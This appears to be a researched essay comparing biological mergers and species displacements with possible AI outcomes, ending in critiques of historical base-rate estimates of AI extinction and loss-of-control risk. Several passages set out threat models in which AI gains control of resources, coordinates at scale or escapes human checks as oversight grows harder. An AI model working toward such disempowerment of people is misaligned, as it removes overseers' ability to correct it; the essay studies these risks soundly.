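Genes then moved from the bacterium to the host. When a bacterium inside the cell dies, fragments of its DNA can end up in the host's chromosomes. This still happens with chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. In a 2003 experiment with tobacco, about one pollen grain in 16,000 had a newly transferred piece of chloroplast DNA in its nucleus. Once the host has a working copy of a gene, the bacterium can lose its own copy without harm. Lost genes rarely return to the bacterium, so over time genes move almost entirely from bacterium to host.

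A protein made from a transferred gene may still have to reach the mitochondrion. Most such proteins begin with a short sequence that marks them for import, which channels in the mitochondrial membranes recognise. Kay and colleagues date duplications in two families of import proteins to between 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago, so this system began to develop soon after the merger. It also allowed the host to send in proteins that had never belonged to the bacterium. According to Chen and colleagues, only about 15% of the ancestral mitochondrial proteins that came from bacteria or archaea can be traced to alphaproteobacteria.

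The table shows how few genes mitochondria have kept.

| Genome | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living alphaproteobacterium | About 3,800 |
| *Pelagibacter*, an ocean alphaproteobacterium with an unusually small genome | About 1,350 |
| Most gene-rich mitochondria known | 66 |
| Human mitochondria | 13 |
| Baker's yeast mitochondria | 8 |
| Malaria parasite mitochondria | 3 |

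The human mitochondrial genome has 37 genes, of which 13 encode proteins and 24 encode RNA molecules that help build proteins. Human mitochondria contain about 1,135 kinds of protein, so the nucleus encodes roughly 99% of them.

Mitochondria have lost the ability to reproduce independently. They still divide, but they need proteins encoded in the nucleus to do so, and they reach the next generation only if their host reproduces. As a result, what helps the mitochondrial genome spread usually helps the nuclear genome too, but not always. In many flowering plants, some mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to offspring through the seeds, so the loss of pollen doesn't stop these genes from being passed on, and they spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved repeatedly.

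Most animals also inherit mitochondria from only one parent. Rainey (2023) says in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that inheriting them from both would probably lead to conflicts that harm the offspring.

### Partners or captives?

The archaeon was the incumbent in the sense that the bacterium moved into its cell. The bacterium was probably better at using oxygen, which had recently begun to accumulate in the air. Both left a very large number of descendants. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, and almost every plant cell has mitochondria. A typical human cell has hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA.

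Some biologists nevertheless describe mitochondria as captives. Free-living bacteria gain nothing by giving away ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, but mitochondria export most of what they make. The protein that exports it seems to have evolved in the host lineage. Cells also destroy damaged mitochondria and control when the others divide. The bacterium's lineage therefore has a great many descendants but very little control over the cell, and whether a biologist calls it a partner or a captive depends on which of these they consider.

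Free-living relatives of both partners survived the merger. *Pelagibacter* and its close relatives make up about a quarter of the microbial cells near the ocean surface, and Asgard archaea are widespread in oxygen-free mud.

The host's closest relatives may have fared worse. If complex hosts existed long before the merger, some presumably never acquired mitochondria. But biologists know of no living eukaryote whose ancestors never had them, according to *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*. Perhaps the merged lineage outcompeted the others, in which case merging saved one lineage of incumbents while its relatives died out. Speijer argues that this explanation fits poorly with a late merger, in which mitochondria contributed little to the host's complexity, and suggests that complex hosts without mitochondria may never have existed.

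### How often organisms merge

All known mitochondria come from one merger. Chloroplasts came from another, 1 to 1.5 billion years ago, when a eukaryote took in a cyanobacterium. Other eukaryotes later acquired chloroplasts by taking in algae that already had them. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium only about 100 million years ago.

In 2024 Tyler Coale, Jonathan Zehr and colleagues reported a fourth case, the nitroplast, which lives inside a marine alga and turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. It descends from a cyanobacterium that began living inside the host about 100 million years ago. It now divides in step with the alga's cell and imports proteins encoded in the alga's nucleus, so the researchers classified it as part of the cell instead of a separate organism. Many other bacteria live permanently inside hosts without becoming so integrated.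 *Buchnera*, for example, has supplied aphids with nutrients for well over 100 million years and still has around 600 genes.

Only four such mergers are known from the past two billion years, but two of them are only about 100 million years old, which suggests that older mergers may have disappeared. If two had formed in every 100 million years, there would have been about 40 in all, and most would have no known descendants. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate.

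Unsuccessful mergers would be even harder to detect. A merger can fail because the host digests the bacterium or dies from the infection, or because the bacterium doesn't reach the host's offspring. Such cells hardly ever fossilise, and if the pair leaves no descendants, there is no trace of it in living genomes. At most, a few transferred genes might remain in a host that lost its bacterium. The genes from other bacteria that Bernabeu and colleagues found could have come from temporary partners, but ordinary gene transfer between neighbours could also explain them. We therefore know of some successful mergers, but not how many began.

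In 2024 Gabriel Giger, Julia Vorholt and colleagues tried to start a partnership between two organisms by injecting bacteria into a fungus with a very fine hollow needle. The attempt failed with *E. coli* because the fungus built walls around the bacteria. A second species, which naturally lives in other strains of the fungus, got into the spores and so into the next generation. Spores containing bacteria germinated poorly at first, so the researchers selected them for several generations, and germination improved greatly as the fungus accumulated mutations. Two organisms can thus begin to adapt to each other quickly, although in this experiment the researchers ensured that only fungi carrying bacteria reproduced.

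A merger can also end after more than a billion years. The single-celled *Monocercomonoides exilis* descends from ancestors with mitochondria but seems to have lost them completely. It gets energy without oxygen, and it uses genes from other bacteria to make iron-sulphur clusters, which was the last essential function of its mitochondria. Chen and colleagues found no convincing signs of a hidden mitochondrion among its proteins. They are less sure about *Skoliomonas litria*, another species that may have lost its mitochondria, because it still has proteins typical of mitochondrial membranes.

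### Would people and AI merge?

The second species argument treats people and AI as rivals, but some writers expect them to merge or depend on each other. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explains that a merger in the biological sense requires the partners' reproductive interests to align and their offspring to inherit the partnership as a unit. Natural selection can then favour pairs that work well together.

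In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he prefers a merger. It could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thinks it has already begun, because phones and social media direct much of what people do. He described the aim differently in May 2026, when, according to The Nation (2026), he said that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

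Phones and chatbots influence people without meeting Rainey's conditions. A chatbot's maker can copy, change or withdraw it whether or not its users have children. Altman also hopes for "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being, but the merger that produced mitochondria left one genome largely in control of the other. If people and AI want the same thing, as he assumes, they are less like the bacterium and archaeon of the hydrogen hypothesis, which used different resources.

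Richards and colleagues base their case for human survival on AI's dependence on people rather than on merger. In their view, a superintelligent AI would preserve humanity because it would recognise that it needs people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They consider mutual benefit far more likely than competition, unless machines come to run the whole supply chain from mining to chip factories.

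That exception matters because dependence protects a partner only while nothing else can do its job. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* needed mitochondria until they had another way to make iron-sulphur clusters. Dependence is also weak evidence of how well the needed partner will fare. Eukaryotes closely control the mitochondria they depend on, and people have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age despite needing plants. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that an AI would eliminate people while it still needed them, but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep control.

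Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg go further in a 2025 opinion piece, arguing that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into a single evolutionary individual (the opening appears in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might provide reproduction and energy in it while AI handled information. Hochberg says such a merger would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

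In his 2023 paper, Rainey proposed a simple way to create shared inheritance. A law would require everyone to have an AI device, and would require parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI from the same parents, and selection could act on the combination.

An experiment with bacteria in the same paper shows that outside rules can have this effect. The researchers started with two strains, identical except that one glowed green and the other red, in 60 small wells. Every two days, they took samples from 30 wells to start the next generation of 60. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. Both strains survived when the researchers instead chose the wells with the most even mixture.

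The same process would be very slow in people. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take more than 900 years. A software update could also erase the differences between inherited AIs overnight, leaving little variation for selection to act on. People may well come to depend on AI quickly, but through habit and institutions, long before selection had aligned their reproduction with that of their devices.

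Rainey accepts in the 2026 paper that today's large language models do not meet the requirement. They improve through retraining and may influence which people have children, but a person and a model do not produce new pairs like themselves. He suggests that businesses might come closer. A company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to a new company and recruit people to work with it. If the new companies resembled their parents, competition could favour those that copied themselves best. This could happen much faster than human evolution, but it would not align the reproduction of people and AI, because the companies could replace their staff by hiring. Rainey expects the companies to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

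Even a merger that met every condition might leave people in the weaker position. The archaeon that took in the bacterium gave rise to the nucleus, but Rainey says nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a merger will control the result. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. AI's origin in human society wouldn't protect them either. Contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams began as the animals' own cells, and they now spread between animals as separate lineages that harm their hosts.

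## Whether biological advantages resemble general intelligence

Most newcomers in the history of life succeeded through a narrow advantage, such as using oxygen, grinding leaves or climbing trees at night. The second species argument concerns a newcomer with a much broader one. If a broad advantage works differently, the biological cases are weaker evidence about AI. Some studies address this more directly by testing whether animals with larger brains do better than others when they reach a new place or face a crisis.

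### Fitness and general intelligence

In biology, fitness is an organism's success at leaving descendants in a particular environment, so the same trait can raise fitness in one place and lower it in another. C4 grasses, for example, displaced older grasses in hot, dry country but have little advantage in cool places.

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it formally as success at reaching goals across a wide range of environments. In simplified form,

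G = Σ w(E) × V(E)

V(E) is how well an agent does in environment E, w(E) is the weight given to that environment, and Σ is the sum over all environments. Fitness resembles a single V(E), with leaving descendants as the goal. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, a study of two related lizard species, applies a similar idea to animals. The study counts an animal as intelligent if it can quickly solve new problems that matter to its species, solve one problem in several ways, and solve several kinds of problem.

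Some species, such as bacteria, are very fit without being intelligent, and an intelligent machine need not reproduce. But when a general ability raises fitness, it may do so in many places at once. Suppose an incumbent lives in ten habitats and has a niche overlap of 0.9 with each of two newcomers. It can coexist with a newcomer in a habitat only if the ratio of their fitnesses there is between 0.9 and 1.11. The first newcomer is a specialist, 1.5 times as fit as the incumbent in one habitat and 0.7 times as fit in the other nine. It takes over the one habitat and fails to establish itself in the rest. The second is a generalist, only 1.2 times as fit as the incumbent but in all ten habitats, and it eliminates the incumbent.

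Many incumbents have survived in places where the newcomer had no advantage, as red squirrels did in conifer forests and anaerobes did in mud. A general ability could eliminate such refuges, and a generalist's niche also overlaps with those of more species. But general intelligence takes energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a large brain can be a handicap where intelligence brings little benefit.

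### Larger brains and success in new places

Biologists can give intelligence tests to only a few species, so they usually rely on relative brain size, which is the size of a species' brain compared with the size expected for its body weight. This is a rough measure. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports tests on 203 birds from 15 songbird species. Species with larger brains did better at extracting hidden food, but not on tests of learning or self-control.

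Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected records of mammals that people had released outside their native ranges. The animals established lasting populations in 343 of 446 introductions, or 77%. Neither brain size nor body size predicted success by itself, but relative brain size did. The statistical model had the form

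ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bR + other terms

where p is the chance of success and R is relative brain size on a logarithmic scale. The slope b was 1.45, with a standard error of 0.64. It rose to 1.94, with the same standard error, once the model allowed for how many animals people had released and how many kinds of habitat the species used.

At the higher slope, a brain twice the expected size would raise an average species' chance from 77% to about 86% if the scale uses base-10 logarithms, or 93% if it uses natural ones. This advantage is useful but hardly overwhelming. The number of animals released had even stronger statistical support than brain size.

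The finding extended earlier results for birds in New Zealand (2000) and worldwide (2005). *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) then examined 561 introductions of amphibians and reptiles. Larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions of the world, although the estimates for three of the six were too uncertain to rule out no effect. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food may be too scarce there for a large brain to be worth the energy it uses.

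They also question whether intelligence explains the pattern at all. Amphibians and reptiles have no direct equivalent of the forebrain that supports flexible behaviour in mammals and birds. A larger brain might instead give them sharper senses or better control of movement. The same explanation could account for part of the result in mammals, since Sol and colleagues also measured whole brains.

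Several other tests found no effect of brain size. *Practical Fishkeeping*'s *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes John Drake's study of 39 introduced fish species, which found that parental care and the number of offspring mattered but brain size did not. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that larger-brained parrots were more likely to breed in the wild in the United States. The only significant factor was the time since people first introduced a species. However, all parrots have fairly large brains, so comparing them with one another could easily miss an effect that would appear in a comparison of parrots with pigeons.

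This explanation fits natural colonists less well. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 121 bird families and found that those with larger brains were no more likely to have species on islands. Island birds have relatively large brains, but they seem to have evolved them after arriving. A review, *How to behave when marooned*, lists a similar result for 40 species of crows and ravens. Large brains may do little to help birds cross an ocean, but introduced species don't need to make the crossing themselves because people carry them. These findings therefore don't directly contradict those of Sol and colleagues.

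A large brain is also only one way of coping with a difficult environment. Grouse have small brains and live all year in places with harsh, changeable weather, according to *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* found that carnivoran species with relatively larger brains tend to occupy smaller geographic ranges. Overall, larger brains probably do help land animals that people have moved, but the effect is moderate and depends on the place.

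### Larger brains and survival in a crisis

The extinctions of the last ice age provide a different test, because many mammals faced human hunters and a rapidly changing climate at about the same time. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brain sizes of 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with those of 291 living species. It estimated brain size from the volume inside the skull, which closely matches it.

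| How the comparison treats related species | How much larger survivors' brains were, for their body weight |
|---|---|
| Ignores relatedness | 83% |
| Allows for differences between orders of mammals | 53% |
| Allows for the whole family tree | 14% |

The fall from 83% to 14% suggests that much of the raw difference comes from which branches of the family tree died out. Ground sloths, glyptodonts and giant marsupials had small brains, but they were also huge and lived on continents whose animals had never met people. The largest extinct ground sloth in the data weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest living member of its order, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. Body weight was the best predictor of extinction, but adding brain size improved the prediction even after the model allowed for relatedness, so brain size probably mattered too.

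The advantage of a relatively large brain may be much older than human hunting. Eric Abelson reports in the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* that carnivores with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive over most of the past 40 million years.

Mammals after the dinosaurs are a counterexample. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, combined scans of 34 fossil skulls with earlier data. They found that mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains during the first ten million years after the impact, so their relative brain size fell below that of mammals from the age of dinosaurs. Mammals still spread into many of the places the dinosaurs had left. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out*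 (2022) explains that large brains use a lot of energy and would probably have been a handicap in the upheaval after the impact.

Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, between 56 and 34 million years ago, and did so independently in several lineages, including the ancestors of today's horses, dogs and primates. Most of the growth was in parts of the brain that combine information from the senses and control eye movements. Bertrand and colleagues link this growth to ecosystems becoming more crowded and competitive. If they are right, intelligence gave little advantage while food and space were plentiful, but much more once animals had to compete for them.

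### Surviving is not displacing

These studies mostly measure whether larger-brained animals survive, but the second species argument depends on whether they eliminate other species. For an introduced species, the chance of eliminating an incumbent is the chance of establishing itself multiplied by the chance of eliminating the incumbent once established. If a larger brain raised the first chance from 77% to 86% and didn't change the second, the combined chance would rise by only about a tenth. A direct test would rank newcomers by intelligence and count the incumbents each one eliminated. The brown tree snake would probably rank low in intelligence despite having eliminated many incumbents.

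The Eocene mammals come closest to a case of displacement. As the larger-brained orders spread, the smaller-brained groups that had flourished after the impact declined and eventually died out. This resembles the double wedge that once made clams seem to have outcompeted brachiopods. It needs the same caution, because Bertrand and colleagues did not test whether one group caused the other's decline, and the orders differed in many ways besides their brains.

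A more recent possible example comes from mainland Australia. Dembitzer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that dingoes outcompeted thylacines and Tasmanian devils there partly because dingoes had larger brains. Both marsupials survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. But dingoes also hunt in groups, and the mainland's human population was probably growing at about the time the marsupials disappeared there, so it is hard to separate the effect of brain size from these other possible causes.

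Tarquini and colleagues found no sign that northern carnivores caused the replacement of South America's native predators. This weakens the claim, made by some writers, that larger brains helped the carnivores replace them, because that claim assumes the carnivores were the cause. The more modest claim that larger brains helped the immigrants settle might still be true.

### Elephants, mice and human culture

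Sceptics have simpler examples showing that more intelligent animals are not always more successful. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them, and Grace and Young make the same point with beetles. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice, yet wild chimpanzees live only in parts of Africa while house mice live across most of the world.

However, elephants and moths need such different things that neither would gain much by displacing the other. These examples refute a general rule that the more intelligent species dominates, but they are weak evidence about competitors with similar needs. Humans' needs, by contrast, overlap with those of nearly every large animal because humans farm, build on or harvest so much of the land.

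Richards and colleagues object to the idea of dominance. They say that biologists mostly use the word for relationships within a species, and that different species form a web of dependence with no top or bottom. Their complaint about the vocabulary is reasonable, but people still usually get their way when they and other animals want the same land. Their example of Devonian plants also shows that a newcomer can do great damage without intelligence.

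One reply to all these examples is that a species needs a large advantage in intelligence to take over. A slightly cleverer animal still depends on its teeth and muscles, but a much cleverer one can invent weapons, traps and farming. This is plausible, and it would explain why elephants and chimpanzees never took over. But it also weakens the argument, because only humans have crossed the proposed threshold. The other animals are then not evidence for or against the conclusion, and one case does not show where the threshold lies.

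Human history also fits the claim that culture matters more than individual brainpower. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but the population stayed small for most of the time since then. It grew large as people accumulated tools, crops and institutions that no individual could have invented. Intelligence was evidently not enough for this, though it was necessary, since other animals' traditions build up very little.

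AI would not have to build a culture from nothing, as early humans did, because developers train it on much of what people have written. But it lacks the other things that make a culture powerful, including factories, legal authority and control of land. It would have to get these from people, by persuasion, by force or because people hand them over.

AI Impacts also mentions the calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate humans. The example shows why a high score on one task should not be treated as general ability. It fit earlier AI better than present systems, which can write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out research tasks.

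These systems have uneven abilities and sometimes fail at things people find easy, but those abilities are still far broader than most biological advantages.

### How AI compares with past newcomers

Steinhardt looked for common causes of extinctions and the worst human catastrophes. His list includes large natural events, self-replicating organisms that the victims are not adapted to, coordinated groups of people, political repression or disruption, and the after-effects of other disasters. He thinks AI shares important features with both the organisms and the coordinated groups.

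Newcomer species usually adapt to a new place over generations, and incumbents adapt to them equally slowly, so whether incumbents survive can depend on how much time they have to adapt. In Steinhardt's figures for the last ice age, 5% of the larger mammal species died out in Africa south of the Sahara, compared with 66% in North America and 67% in Australia and nearby islands. African mammals had lived alongside human ancestors while those ancestors gradually became better hunters. Climate also contributed to the losses in some regions, but the contrast suggests that gradual exposure to humans gave African species time to adapt.

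AI is changing much faster than those hunters did, over months instead of thousands of generations. So far the change comes largely from developers training new versions, so it resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. People can also adapt quickly, by learning and making rules instead of evolving.

The ability to use a wide range of resources is a less obvious match for general intelligence. Steinhardt counts a varied diet among the reasons that human hunters were so destructive. AI uses a very narrow range of resources, electricity and computer chips, but can do many kinds of work with them. It therefore competes little with people for food but could compete heavily for jobs and decision-making. Losing those would reduce people's control well before it threatened their survival.

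AI has an advantage over any earlier newcomer in coordination and copying. Steinhardt suggests that evolution adapted people to cooperate in groups of about 150, while developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size. This has partly happened, as AI agents now work in large teams. A species that doubled every year would need about 20 years to grow from one pair to a million pairs, whereas a company can start many copies of a model as soon as it has the computers to run them. But it can't run more copies than those computers can handle, and copies with the same training can share the same mistakes.

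No newcomer except humans has had much foresight. The snakes on Guam, for example, ate most of their larger prey and then went hungry. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says humans "can anticipate threats and plan around them", and he expects a superintelligent machine to do this far better. Current AI agents can plan and carry out tasks with many steps, but that does not show how well they would anticipate an opponent.

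AI's dependence on people weakens the comparison with species that eliminated others. Steinhardt concludes that a species that eliminates another usually does not rely on it, and AI still relies on people. Richards and colleagues add that each step towards automating AI's supply chain would give people a chance to intervene, and that robots have improved more slowly than software. This dependence protects people only until machines can do the work that AI needs from them.

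The largest difference may be that people can anticipate AI. Ground sloths and the birds of Guam could not study new predators or block their arrival. People design AI systems deliberately, and can test them, restrict them or refuse to build them. Grace and Young record the argument that people could track which systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, much as customers do with companies that are more capable than any one customer.

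That works only while people can judge what the systems are doing, which will probably get harder as the systems outperform the people checking them. People also have to act on what they see, which is difficult when some people would benefit from a system and others would bear the risk.

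## Turning the cases into a base rate

Despite these differences between AI and past newcomers, Freitas-Groff and Steinhardt have used history to estimate how dangerous AI could be. Freitas-Groff relies mainly on species that humans and other animals eliminated, and Steinhardt on wars, famines and epidemics. Their methods are simple enough to check, and their estimates depend mostly on which events they count.

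### An estimate from apes, primates and island birds

Freitas-Groff begins with the megafauna, the large animals that people met as they spread across the world. About half of those species died out after people arrived. Applied directly to AI, that rate would give humans a 50% chance of extinction. But he thinks humans may be exceptional, because as far as he knows no other intelligent species has caused an extinction. So he also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%.

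He adds introduced mammals on islands, using data from Blackburn and colleagues. Each extra kind of predator raised a bird species' chance of disappearing by about 0.58 percentage points, while extra plant-eaters had no effect. Other estimates count genera instead of species, or use the 16% of living mammal species that could die out within a century.

To get a figure for AI's first fifty years, he also has to decide how fast AI would act. If it acted as slowly as a biological species, little would happen in fifty years, so he sets the estimates based on humans to zero. If the number of computations matters more than the number of years, AI could go through the equivalent of all human history in that time. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

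The weighted arithmetic mean of his fifty-year estimates is 6.69%, and the weighted geometric mean is 0.52%. A later part of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.91%, a similar gap.

The gap arises because large estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while very small ones can greatly lower the geometric mean. Four of his starting figures are 50%, 6.25%, 0.58% and 0.11%. Their arithmetic mean is 14%, nearly all of it due to the 50%. To get the geometric mean, he converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fourth root of the product of the four odds, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 2.5%. If the smallest figure were 0.001% instead of 0.11%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.8%.

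The arithmetic mean is right for a forecaster who thinks one of the four figures is correct but doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all four are rough measurements of the same quantity. The first case fits better here, since the figures come from different ideas of what AI resembles. That favours the arithmetic mean, which gives the higher result, although that result still depends on the weights, which Freitas-Groff chose by judgement.

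### Is every ape species a trial?

Dividing by eight treats the appearance of each great ape species as a trial of the same experiment, with one success and seven failures. Freitas-Groff does this because apes have large frontal lobes, use tools and generally resemble humans. He also uses the numbers of apes and primates as rough stand-ins for the number of species whose brains are at least as large, relative to body size, as a gorilla's or a whale's.

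But the second species argument concerns a newcomer far more capable than the incumbents around it. Orangutans evolved from other apes with similar abilities, so the fact that they didn't eliminate other species is weak evidence about such a newcomer. Freitas-Groff also leaves out extinct species to avoid counting very short-lived ones, but this removes some of the most relevant cases, such as *Homo erectus*, which reached Asia with stone tools nearly two million years ago. Some commenters would rather use Neanderthals and other human relatives as the incumbents, because their niches overlapped more with ours.

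A strict judge might therefore count one trial, and a generous one hundreds. The effect is easy to calculate with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard starting point for a forecaster who knows almost nothing about a rate. It allows every rate between 0 and 1 but gives extra weight to rates near either end. After s wide displacements in n trials, the expected rate is

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With one wide displacement, the results are:

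| Number of trials | Expected rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (humans) | 75% | 15% to over 99.9% |
| 8 (great apes) | 17% | 1.4% to 45% |
| 450 (primates) | 0.3% | 0.02% to 1.0% |

The range for 450 trials does not overlap with either of the others, so the choice of what to count as a trial matters more than statistical uncertainty. The choice of prior matters much less. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 67%, 20% and 0.4%. These are rates of wide displacement, which a particular incumbent may survive. About half of the megafauna species survived humans, so a particular incumbent's chance of extinction would be roughly half of each figure.

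The table assumes that the trials are independent, but apes inherited many of the same traits from common ancestors. A formula from survey statistics adjusts for this. If c is the correlation between any two trials, n trials provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight apes are worth 1.8 independent trials, and 450 primates are worth only 2.0. If the single success shrinks in the same proportion, the expected rates become 26% for apes and 17% for primates. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows that hundreds of related species may add very little evidence. Most of the 17% comes from the prior.

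Freitas-Groff applies the Beta prior to inventions rather than species. None of the inventions that people might have expected to cause human extinction has done so, which makes the expected rate 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of trials. He gets about 5% when he groups similar inventions into categories and 0.6% when he counts each one separately. Both estimates use the same history, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from how he counts the trials.

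### Steinhardt's estimate from human catastrophes

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt counts events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He finds 11 since 1500, or about 0.02 a year, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Among such events, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so he expects one that kills 10% of humanity about 0.002 times a year, which is a 5% chance over 25 years.

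He then adds 10 percentage points for AI. This is a judgement based partly on the features that AI shares with invasive species and coordinated groups of people, and he leaves the full justification to a later post. The other 5 points of his 15% total come from the historical record and have nothing to do with AI. His figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, so it isn't comparable with Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction.

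Steinhardt's pattern can't be extended to extinction. If it could, an event that killed everyone would occur once every 5,000 years, and a species facing that risk would have almost no chance of lasting as long as humans have. The pattern must therefore stop holding somewhere between events that kill 10% of people and events that kill everyone. One reason, given in *Extinction of the human species*, is that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live.

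The rate may also be wrong for smaller catastrophes. The number of recorded events jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which Steinhardt attributes to better records. He also wonders whether years are the right unit for measuring the rate. World economic output doubled as many times after 1900 as it had between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes depend on growth, they should now be much more frequent per decade, but he does not see this in his data.

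Steinhardt uses the extinctions of other species mainly to find common causes, and does not turn them into a probability for AI. But his review raises a problem for Freitas-Groff's starting figure of 50%, which probably includes some species that would have died out without people. About 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Following a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, Steinhardt attributes almost all the losses in Australia and most of those in North America to people, but most of those in Eurasia to climate.

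### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several recent estimates of AI risk rely on judgement instead of a reference class. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. The models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because developers train them on much of the same human writing, so their answers, like the cases of related primates, are not independent.

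*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out scenarios for AI risk but finds no historical precedents or close analogies for calculating their probabilities. It reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Leaders of AI companies have given figures of about 10–25%. These numbers may not refer to the same event, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

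Even people answering the same question disagree widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with good track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%.

Track records can't show which group is closer. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never reports less than 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better. So a person could exaggerate rare dangers for a lifetime and nobody could tell from the scores.

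### Selection, denominators and loss of control

Another problem with estimates based on past replacements is that people remember the dramatic ones. Suppose one newcomer in 100 displaces incumbents widely, and biologists are fifty times as likely to write about such a newcomer as about any other. About a third of the newcomers they write about will then have displaced incumbents widely. Unrecorded failures, such as escaped birds that die in their first winter, also make newcomers look more dangerous than they are.

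The unit of counting can change the answer just as much. Freitas-Groff's 0.58% is the added risk to one bird species from one more kind of predator. On an island with 40 bird species whose fates were independent, the predator would have a 1 − (1 − 0.0058)⁴⁰, or about 21%, chance of eliminating at least one. That 21% is the relevant figure for whether introduced predators cause extinctions, but the 0.58% is more relevant to the fate of one particular incumbent, as humans would be.

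Loss of control is even harder to measure. Freitas-Groff measures it by the share of resources a newcomer takes, but for humans that share depends on which resource is counted. People use about half the world's land but only 15% of its surface, and people and their domesticated species make up about 0.02% of all living matter by weight. After adjusting such figures for apes and primates, he gets an arithmetic mean of 6.0% and a geometric mean of 0.014% for the first fifty years.

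In his summary, he says that AI control of resources is much more likely than human extinction, with means of roughly 16–26% for control and 0.03–4% for extinction. The species cases don't support this contrast, since their arithmetic means are 6.0% and 6.7%. The contrast comes from his other classes, which include the resources of governments and companies, the share of work that machines could automate, and inventions that transformed society. These are poor measures of lost control, because governments consist of people and a factory owner can automate a job without giving up the factory. The 16–26% is better read as an estimate of how much AI will matter than as the chance that people will lose control to it.

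### Reference-class tennis

Critics call a dispute over such estimates "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. One side compares AI to the arrival of humans, and the other compares it to previous inventions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also complains that people use reference classes to end a conversation by dismissing any detailed argument that leads to a different answer.

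Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it. He has three replies to the charge of tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and a comparison shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. His arithmetic means for extinction are:

- 0.005% from known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons;
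- 0.07% from the harm done by AI systems so far;
- 2.3% from serious defects in products such as cars and drugs;
- 3.9% from threatening inventions;
- 6.7% from newly capable species.

The last reply is the most convincing. The list shows that someone who expects a high risk on historical grounds is relying on the human case or on inventions, while someone who expects a negligible risk is treating AI more like an asteroid. Both then know what to argue about. The range itself is less useful, because Freitas-Groff's overall estimates for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which excludes near-certain doom but hardly any other common view.

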